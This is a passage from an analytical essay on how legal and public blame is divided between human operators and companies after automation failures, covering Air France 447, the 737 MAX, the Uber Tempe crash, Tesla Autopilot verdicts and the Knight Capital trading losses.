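Much of the explanation lies in the aircraft's design and the crew's training. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the messages they displayed listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and replaced one another quickly. Guidance bars on the main display vanished and reappeared, and may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Elish suggests that years of relying on automation had also worn down their flying skills, though experiments can test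 that better than a single crash can. The BEA found that pilots in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, and it expected other crews to do the same.

The earlier incidents are also evidence against the crew. By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 cases of probes icing up at high altitude, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*. Pilots in known cases had repeatedly failed to apply the official procedure, but none had strayed seriously from the flight path. Even in alternate law, an A330 holds its height fairly well if the pilot does little. The strong pull upwards was therefore a mistake that most pilots in a similar position had avoided.

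The figures can also support a defence of the crew. If about one crew in 20 reacts badly to a sudden failure, an airline that keeps exposing crews to that failure will eventually lose a plane. The airline and the manufacturer can see this pattern, but each crew may meet the failure only once. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace this probe model, and the first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

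### From the 2012 report to the 2026 verdict

The BEA does not apportion blame, as its report states at the start. But the report's summary of the accident lists six events. The first is the disagreement between the speed readings, and the other five are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. The causes of those mistakes, including poor training and the missing display, are in a separate list. A journalist who copied only the first list would have made the crew look responsible for almost everything.

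Elish's claim that coverage of Air France 447 focused on the pilots fits general American news better than it fits the publications that pilots read. CNN's headline was that the pilots had failed to react swiftly, and Elish found the history of the probes in the second half of the story. The trade press was more balanced. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) put the iced probes first, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reported both the pilots' errors and the companies' earlier knowledge of the problem with the probes.

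In France, prosecutors can charge a company with involuntary manslaughter. Air France and Airbus stood trial in 2022 over the Rio-Paris crash, and a Paris court acquitted both in April 2023. The judges found that the companies had been careless and were civilly liable, but saw no "certain" causal link between the carelessness and the crash (Boursorama, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2026). The prosecutors had asked for acquittal, but then appealed so that "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" could play out (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). At the second trial, in late 2025, they sought convictions, arguing that the companies were criminally liable despite the pilots' errors (Zougmore, *Crash du Rio-Paris*, 2026).

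On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The judges held that a fault that contributes to a death can make a company guilty even if it isn't the only cause, and that the lower court should have treated the companies' failings as links in one causal chain. Airbus had underestimated how dangerous the icing was and had not properly informed the airlines. Air France had not trained its pilots to handle several failures at once, and had paid too little attention to reports from crews who had met similar problems.

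The court found that Air France and Airbus had left the pilots unequipped for an extremely complex failure, though it did not rule out that the pilots had made errors. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the pilots had done everything they could and that nobody could reproach them for anything. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

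If any contributing fault is enough for guilt, the court could have convicted the companies and still found the crew partly at fault. It went further and cleared the crew completely, which is debatable because earlier flights had survived icing. The pilots had died in the crash and were not on trial, but the defendants had good reason to blame them, and Airbus had argued that their actions were erratic. The judge was responding to that defence.

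The conviction may not stand, because both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews points of law. According to Boursorama's *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris, Airbus et Air France*, Air France noted that French judges had twice ruled out its criminal liability. The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* predicted that further appeals could take years and would be more about legal technicalities than events in the cockpit.

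Each fine comes to less than €1,000 per death and, according to The Nightly, equals a few minutes of either company's revenue. A penalty that small gives a company almost no financial reason to spend more on safety, though damage to its reputation and the compensation it owes the families might. Air France paid €17,500 per victim in 2009 (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026), well before any court had ruled on liability.

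### Refutation or slow correction?

The verdict refutes the strongest version of the crumple-zone account, in which blame settles on the operator and stays there. Elish herself expects only that crumple zones will form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, and the headlines of 2012 are consistent with that. This narrower claim is difficult to test, because blaming the pilots counts as confirmation and convicting the companies 17 years later counts as a slow correction. To be falsifiable, the account would have to specify how long misplaced blame lasts or what damage it does in the meantime.

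The delay also had causes largely unrelated to automation. The recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years, and French courts are slow. In September 2026, a Paris court fined another company, Swiftair, €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight that killed 116 people. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported the relief of families who had waited 4,449 days. The Air France families' wait also ended with a corporate conviction and the same small fine.

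Most of the facts that the appeal court used against Air France and Airbus were already in the BEA's report in 2012. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations to the authorities, and its report lists changes that Air France, Airbus and the European regulator had already made, including to crew training. Accountability, in the sense of explaining and changing conduct, therefore came years before criminal liability. The verdict mattered mostly for the reputations of the pilots and the companies, and for the families, who included relatives of the crew.

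### The pilot in command and the certified autopilot

The American rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft has not changed for decades. Elish writes that courts have consistently upheld it while automation has spread actual control of the plane among many parties. The rule has a sensible purpose, since somebody must be able to decide in an emergency without asking permission. The same regulation allows the pilot in command to break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

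The American rule did not govern Flight 447, a French airliner, but the accident shows the difficulty of relying on any commander in this way. The captain had to rest at some point in a flight of about eleven hours. He could have given specific instructions for the stormy area ahead before he left, but he did not. He came back after the plane had stalled, when his authority was of little use.

The BEA's findings support Elish's argument that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working so long as the pilot has the specified time to take over. The industry's safety analysis classified a total loss of airspeed information as "major", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and control it by setting the plane's pitch and engine thrust. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support this assumption. More generally, it observed that safety analyses that rely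 on the crew always assume they can keep control of the plane and diagnose the problem quickly. Because the analysis had already made the pilots responsible for correcting the problem, the failure to correct it counted as theirs.

Certification also affected how the plane felt to fly. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot must pull back on the controls more and more as a stall approaches, which is a physical warning. An A330 in alternate law gives no such warning and can slow into a stall without any movement of the stick. The authorities had accepted this because computers normally prevent stalls, but that protection does not work in alternate law. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the co-pilot's failure to notice the danger.

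Elish goes too far, though, when she concludes that the human pilot was "the only possible malfunction". Certification standards define when equipment has failed, but investigators and judges can also criticise equipment that meets them. The Pitot probes exceeded the standards, and the Paris court still convicted Airbus for underestimating the danger the probes posed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Therac-25

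Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but its safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and follow an existing procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without reproducing the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

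Much of the early suspicion fell on the pilots and on the Indonesian airline's maintenance. Even after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the crews had not completely followed the procedures. But by then regulators around the world had grounded the plane. Two crews from different airlines had lost planes of the same new model within five months, which made individual error a poor explanation.

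In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government over what its employees had told regulators about MCAS, and agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. No senior executive was charged, and the only individual to stand trial was Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator over pilot training. His defence argued that the company's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement but then settled, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request.

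Elish also argues that the manufacturer took the blame for the Therac-25 because the machine did not perform as designed, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 did. The 737 MAX doesn't fit this explanation, because MCAS responded to the sensor reading as programmed and most of the blame still shifted to Boeing.

In both the Therac-25 and 737 MAX cases, the operators also had no fair chance of understanding the fault, and the accident happened more than once. When different operators suffer the same failure, it is hard to believe that each of them was careless. If it takes repetition to expose a design fault, operators are most at risk of unfair blame when accidents are rare, because there may never be a second one to clear them. Four accidents can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it.

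Blaming a manufacturer also leaves open who within it was responsible. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example of "the problem of many hands" because many people, from programmers to executives, contributed to the machine. Forkner's trial suggests that prosecutors who want to charge an individual may choose an employee whose knowledge and control are disputed.

### Reporting without punishment

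Aviation also has a way to learn about failures without blaming anyone. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish people except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who files a report within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way.

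The case for this approach is that punishment makes people hide information others need. Inspections are a poor substitute for voluntary reports. The BEA calculated that Air France received about 80 official inspections a year for 350,000 flights, and noted that crews generally behave well when an inspector is watching. An inspector is unlikely to learn that a pilot ignored a stall warning because it seemed false, and the pilot probably won't report it if she could lose her job.

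But reports help only if someone acts on them. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox reported the exact mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island, to no effect. The commission found a general lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems without resolving them. Before Flight 447, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators exchanged a lot of information about iced probes, but they concentrated on improving the probes and overlooked that pilots were not applying the procedure. The BEA partly blamed the reports themselves, which were often too imprecise to show what the crew had done.

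The Paris court convicted Air France partly for neglecting what its pilots had reported. Such a ruling could encourage companies to respond to reports, or to collect fewer of them, since an incident file can become evidence of what the company knew. The risk that companies collect fewer reports is smaller where an outside body like NASA receives them. But NASA can only warn people about a hazard, not order them to remove it, so a similar scheme for overseers of AI systems would also need someone with the power to require a response.

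Non-punitive reporting doesn't replace liability. It does nothing for the bereaved, and the American protection doesn't apply after an accident, which is when moral crumple zones form. It works best for finding out that overseers are failing before anyone gets hurt.

### How often crumple zones occur

These cases cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, because an accident in which everyone immediately blamed the right party would attract less discussion. Estimating a rate would require a list of all accidents of a certain kind, including obscure ones, with a record of who took the blame in the first weeks, who took it in the end, and how much control each of them had. The degree of control is a matter of judgement, so people who did not know whom the press had blamed would have to assess it.

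Such a study could use a 1974 proposal by Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation. He argued that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened, and suggested separating the errors that an aircraft's design induces from those caused by ignorance or deliberate bad practice. Investigators could count the design-induced errors, but they would still have to decide how to classify Flight 447, where the design, the training and the co-pilot's reaction all contributed.

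Accident records also omit most cases in which the human did the job well. Crews who flew through ice before Flight 447 and kept control did not make the news. Elish points out that air travel has become much safer as automation has increased, and pilots may deserve part of the credit. Studying only accidents can show what human backups lacked when they failed, but not how many accidents they prevented.

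## Court cases over crashes of automated cars

The pilots of Flight 447 died in the crash, so French judges could try only the companies. The driver of an automated car can survive a crash that kills someone outside it, leaving courts with both a driver and a company to consider. Three American crashes in 2018 and 2019 led to very different results for drivers and companies.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

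On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

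| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other" again and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It works out that she is in the car's path, and holds back from braking for one second |
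| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, about 350 feet away, but the software couldn't predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and then treated her as either standing still or travelling along the next lane like a car. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people who cross in the middle of a block, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

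Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The pause gave the software time to check the danger or the driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert the driver when the pause began. When it ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision completely. In this case, hard braking could only have made the collision less severe.

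Wamsley (2019), in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, quoted the investigators' preliminary finding that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The final report does record an alert, but it came a fifth of a second before impact, too late to be useful.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber's modifications switched off whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, re-enacted the crash on a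 closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

### What Vasquez could have done

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, according to the NTSB. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

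Vasquez told the investigators that she had been using the tablet on which Uber's drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet's records showed that she hadn't touched it. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, an Associated Press report. If that is true, her employer's software helped to distract her. But she had first told the investigators that her own phone was in her purse and the work phone was on the seat.

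The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. Nothing blocked the view, and the streetlights were bright enough. They estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She had information, time, skill and authority, so her situation was very different from that of the operators at Three Mile Island.

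The estimate may be a little generous, because it describes an ordinary driver. A driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian, but someone supervising an automated car must first decide that the car isn't going to brake. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not simply because the software had misclassified something. A careful supervisor might have used up part of the 1.9 seconds waiting to see what the car would do. Later experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation are relevant here, but the crash itself can't show how long a careful supervisor would have taken, since Vasquez wasn't watching.

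### What Uber had done

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let it run more cars. The second person had also been a safeguard, able to spot a pedestrian or notice a driver watching television.

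Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Checks that rare would miss most violations, so the real number was probably much higher. Vasquez had never received a reprimand, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

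By early 2018, Uber had good evidence that its drivers were looking at their phones. The NTSB relates this to automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully the more reliably it works. The investigators wrote that humans are "very poor" at catching automation failures.

Their formal conclusion nevertheless put the driver first. The probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Three contributing factors concerned Uber:

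- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

They called all of these "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". They also named as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

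Like the BEA, the board doesn't assign fault, but the format of its conclusions also encourages readers to rank the parties. Press reports described Vasquez's inattention as the main cause. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the conclusion and in an added statement called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He used the word "complacency" for Uber's managers as well as Vasquez, because the managers had removed the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

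Arizona's rules made the human supervisor more important on paper than in practice. A 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars on public roads, and its only condition on how the cars operated was that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Another order, which the governor signed 17 days before the crash, required companies to confirm in writing that a car with nobody inside could bring itself to a safe stop if its system failed. A company that put a person in the car didn't have to confirm anything. The paperwork was light and the state had no process for verifying it, but the state had accepted a person in the seat in place of evidence that the car could fail safely.

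### The prosecution of Vasquez

In March 2019, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". They had taken the case because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest. The safety board adopted its final report, which included findings on Uber's safety culture, eight months later. Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". The decision covered only the company, so the government could still have charged individual managers.

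Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction is for an "undesignated" felony, which can become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

According to WSIU, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said at the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, said of the crash, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," and argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

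The prosecutor's reading of Vasquez's case is right. Complacency doesn't excuse playing a television show from the start of the trip against a rule she knew, though it might explain why a supervisor's mind wanders after an hour of uneventful driving. The NTSB described her behaviour both as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and as a typical effect of complacency. She deserved some of the blame under the test in Section 2, because she could have changed the outcome and understood what was at stake.

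Morrison's reading is right about Uber, and it is the more useful one for preventing future crashes. The company had 254 of these drivers in Tempe alone and could predict that some would stop watching, though not which. Dismissing nine people hadn't solved the problem. A second person in the car, regular checks of the video or the Volvo's own brakes might each have saved Herzberg, whatever Vasquez was doing.

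Vasquez therefore fits the definition of a moral crumple zone only in part. She had a good deal of control, so the blame she received wasn't entirely misplaced. But her employer had also contributed to the crash in several ways, and she was the only defendant. The criminal case produced no official finding about the employer's share of responsibility.

Uber did suffer other consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests there within eight days. Uber stopped all of its road tests for nine months. By the time it resumed them, it had restored the second person, installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away, removed the one-second pause and changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. The technical conflict that had justified switching off the brakes could evidently be solved. Uber made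 these changes more than four years before Vasquez pleaded guilty, so her conviction can't have caused them.

### Two crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. These drivers are customers, so no employer trains them or watches them on camera. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. WSIU described the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a driver who was using a partly automated system.

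The other crash happened in Florida on 25 April 2019. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) summarises in Chinese the coverage of the dispute by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. George McGee had Autopilot on in his Model S when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

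In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, about $243 million in total. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The plaintiffs answer that defects contributed, and that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Electrek accepts that McGee bears most of the responsibility, but argues that he felt able to use his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to expect Autopilot to prevent a crash.

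The two explanations are compatible. A driver can be reckless partly because a company has exaggerated what its product does, and judging by the percentages it assigned, the jury seems to have believed roughly that. To win outright, Tesla has to persuade the appeal judges either that no reasonable jury could have found a defect or that McGee's conduct was so extreme that nothing Tesla did matters legally. Arguing that he was mostly to blame isn't enough, because the jury agreed and still held Tesla partly liable.

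Business groups are worried about the precedent set by the $243M verdict against Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which a coalition objects to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

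The manufacturers have a point about untried features, because a jury that knows how a crash happened can always think of a device that would have prevented it. But inattentive supervision of a car was a known problem by 2019. The NTSB had already cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, and had asked six makers of partly automated cars to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged and alerting those who weren't.

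The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and that the award has no basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The first argument depends on what Tesla knew about drivers' habits and what it told drivers. The second is weak, because Tesla could have behaved badly even if the driver behaved worse.

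The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia make a narrower argument. They want the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least apply a Florida limit on punitive damages of three times the compensation. With compensation of $43 million, that would cap punitive damages at about $129 million and cut Tesla's total bill to about $172 million. But the ratio of punitive damages to compensation depends on what counts as compensation. If $43 million is 33% of the loss, the whole loss was about $130 million, and the $200 million in punitive damages is only about one and a half times that.

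The plaintiffs filed their answer in September 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict, so the award isn't final.

### Why the driver is convicted and the company pays

| Crash | Driver | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation | Uber: no criminal charge; settled with the family |
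| Florida, April 2019 | Jury assigned 67% of the fault | Tesla: 33% of the fault; about $243 million, under appeal |
| California, December 2019 | Charged with vehicular manslaughter | Tesla: not a defendant in the criminal case |

This pattern comes partly from differences in what lawyers have to prove. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant did a particular thing with a guilty state of mind. The prosecutor in Vasquez's case had a video, a phone record and a rule that she had broken. Uber contributed to the crash through several decisions that different people made over many months, and most of those decisions had a plausible reason. An American company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but the prosecutor would normally have to find an employee whose own conduct was criminal.

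A criminal jury can't assign partial guilt. If Vasquez had gone to trial and the jurors had thought her one-third responsible for the death, they would still have had to convict or acquit her. Uber's failings could at most have raised doubts about her guilt or lightened her sentence, which is why her lawyer brought them up at sentencing. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard experts argue about whether a person can do the job Uber gave her.

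In a product liability case, the injured person has to show that the product was probably defective, or that the company gave inadequate warnings about it, and that this contributed to the harm. They don't need to identify a guilty employee. The jury can then divide the fault by percentage. The injured person also has a reason to sue the company, because it has more money than the driver. Prosecutors don't have that reason, and may find a case against the driver much easier to win.

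These incentives make the outcomes poor evidence of who was responsible. The Tempe crash could have produced a verdict like the one in Florida if Herzberg's family hadn't settled, and McGee's conduct resembled Vasquez's in some ways. Comparing three cases also can't separate the effect of the legal route from differences in the evidence, the defendants' strategies and the state where each case arose.

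Vasquez also differs from McGee in that Uber employed her. Under ordinary American law, an employer must pay for harm that its employees cause through carelessness at work, so in a civil trial Uber would probably have had to pay for Vasquez's share of the fault as well as its own. Tesla doesn't have to pay for McGee's share. If the whole loss was about $130 million, his share was about $87 million, which very few drivers could pay. A company can therefore leave most of the liability with people who can't cover it if its overseers are customers, but not if they are employees.

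Paying only a share of the harm weakens Tesla's incentive to improve its product. Suppose Tesla could have spent $60 million on a system that would have prevented only the Florida crash. The system would have been worth installing, because the crash caused about $130 million of harm, but a company that expected to pay only its $43 million share would have saved money by doing nothing. A company that expected to pay the full $243 million, including punitive damages, would have installed it. That amount is almost twice the harm and would be too much if Tesla had to pay it after every such crash, but many injured people never sue, and others lose or settle for little. The amount would be about right if Tesla paid it after slightly more than half of the crashes it could have prevented.

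A remote operator who supervises driverless taxis from a control room would resemble Vasquez more than McGee. The taxi company would usually have to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness, so it would have a financial reason to give the operator a manageable job. But in a criminal case, the operator could face the same problem Vasquez did. Company logs might record exactly when the operator looked away from a screen, while the decision about how many cars one person should watch could be spread over a dozen meetings.

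Federal law also bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it covers. The rule helps keep investigators out of disputes about liability, and lawyers can prove the same facts with other evidence. But if Herzberg's family had gone to trial, they would have had to establish Uber's failings again themselves.

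## Enforcement records in automated finance

In the American crash cases, the people in the driver's seat faced prosecutors while the companies mostly faced claims for money. Financial regulators can pursue a company and an individual over the same failure, and they don't have to prove a crime. Finance automated early, and its rules have long required firms to name people who answer for particular activities. The regulators' published decisions are therefore good evidence of whom they punish when an automated system fails, and what that person could have done about it.

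### The Market Access Rule

A broker with a direct connection to a stock exchange can send orders faster than anyone can read them. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, to limit the damage such a broker could do by mistake. The broker must have automatic checks that stop certain orders before they reach the market, including those that have an obviously wrong price or size, look like duplicates, or would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

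The automatic checks don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The chief executive never sees the individual orders but must personally certify the system that checks them. The SEC wanted this certification to make senior managers responsible for regularly reviewing the controls.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The best account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

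Knight used a program called SMARS to split large orders into small ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it installed new code in SMARS for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count but did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

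A technician then copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require a second technician to check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the old setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have, and it lost more than $460 million on them.

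Employees had some chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on them when trading began at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, though, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. People stop reading automated messages that rarely need a response, so the mistake lay mostly in how Knight delivered the warning.

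After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they made the accident worse by intervening with poor information.

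The SEC thought Knight could have prevented the whole event with a simple double-check of the installation. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses or profits passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

### What the chief executive signed

Knight's chief executive had signed the required certification in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. According to the SEC, he didn't notice this drafting error and believed he was certifying the right thing. He had received a report with supporting certifications from eight senior employees, who also believed that Knight complied.

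In the reviews behind those nine signatures, compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. Correct wording would have made the certificate clear but false, and the eighth server would still have run Power Peg.

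The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The order treated the defective certificate as the firm's violation, imposed no penalty on the chief executive and didn't name the technician.

The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. The consultant probably mattered more, because Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. It is less clear whether the chief executive deserved a penalty. He believed that the firm complied, but before he signed, staff had told him that the written description of the controls was still under revision. He could have asked why it was unfinished, and he had the authority to delay signing until he got an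 answer.

### The UK's Senior Managers regime

Britain made this kind of responsibility personal through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers, enforces the regime alongside the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which covers how firms treat customers and markets.

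Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that lists what they answer for. The firm also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so when something fails, executives can't each claim to have thought that another was in charge. But the regime doesn't make managers liable for every failure in their area. The PRA's Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires them to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulator's requirements. A regulator therefore has to show what the manager should have done, and that not doing it was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in that job.

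### TSB's migration and its chief information officer

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had been using computer systems owned by its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB moved over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customer data transferred safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in all 550 branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully.

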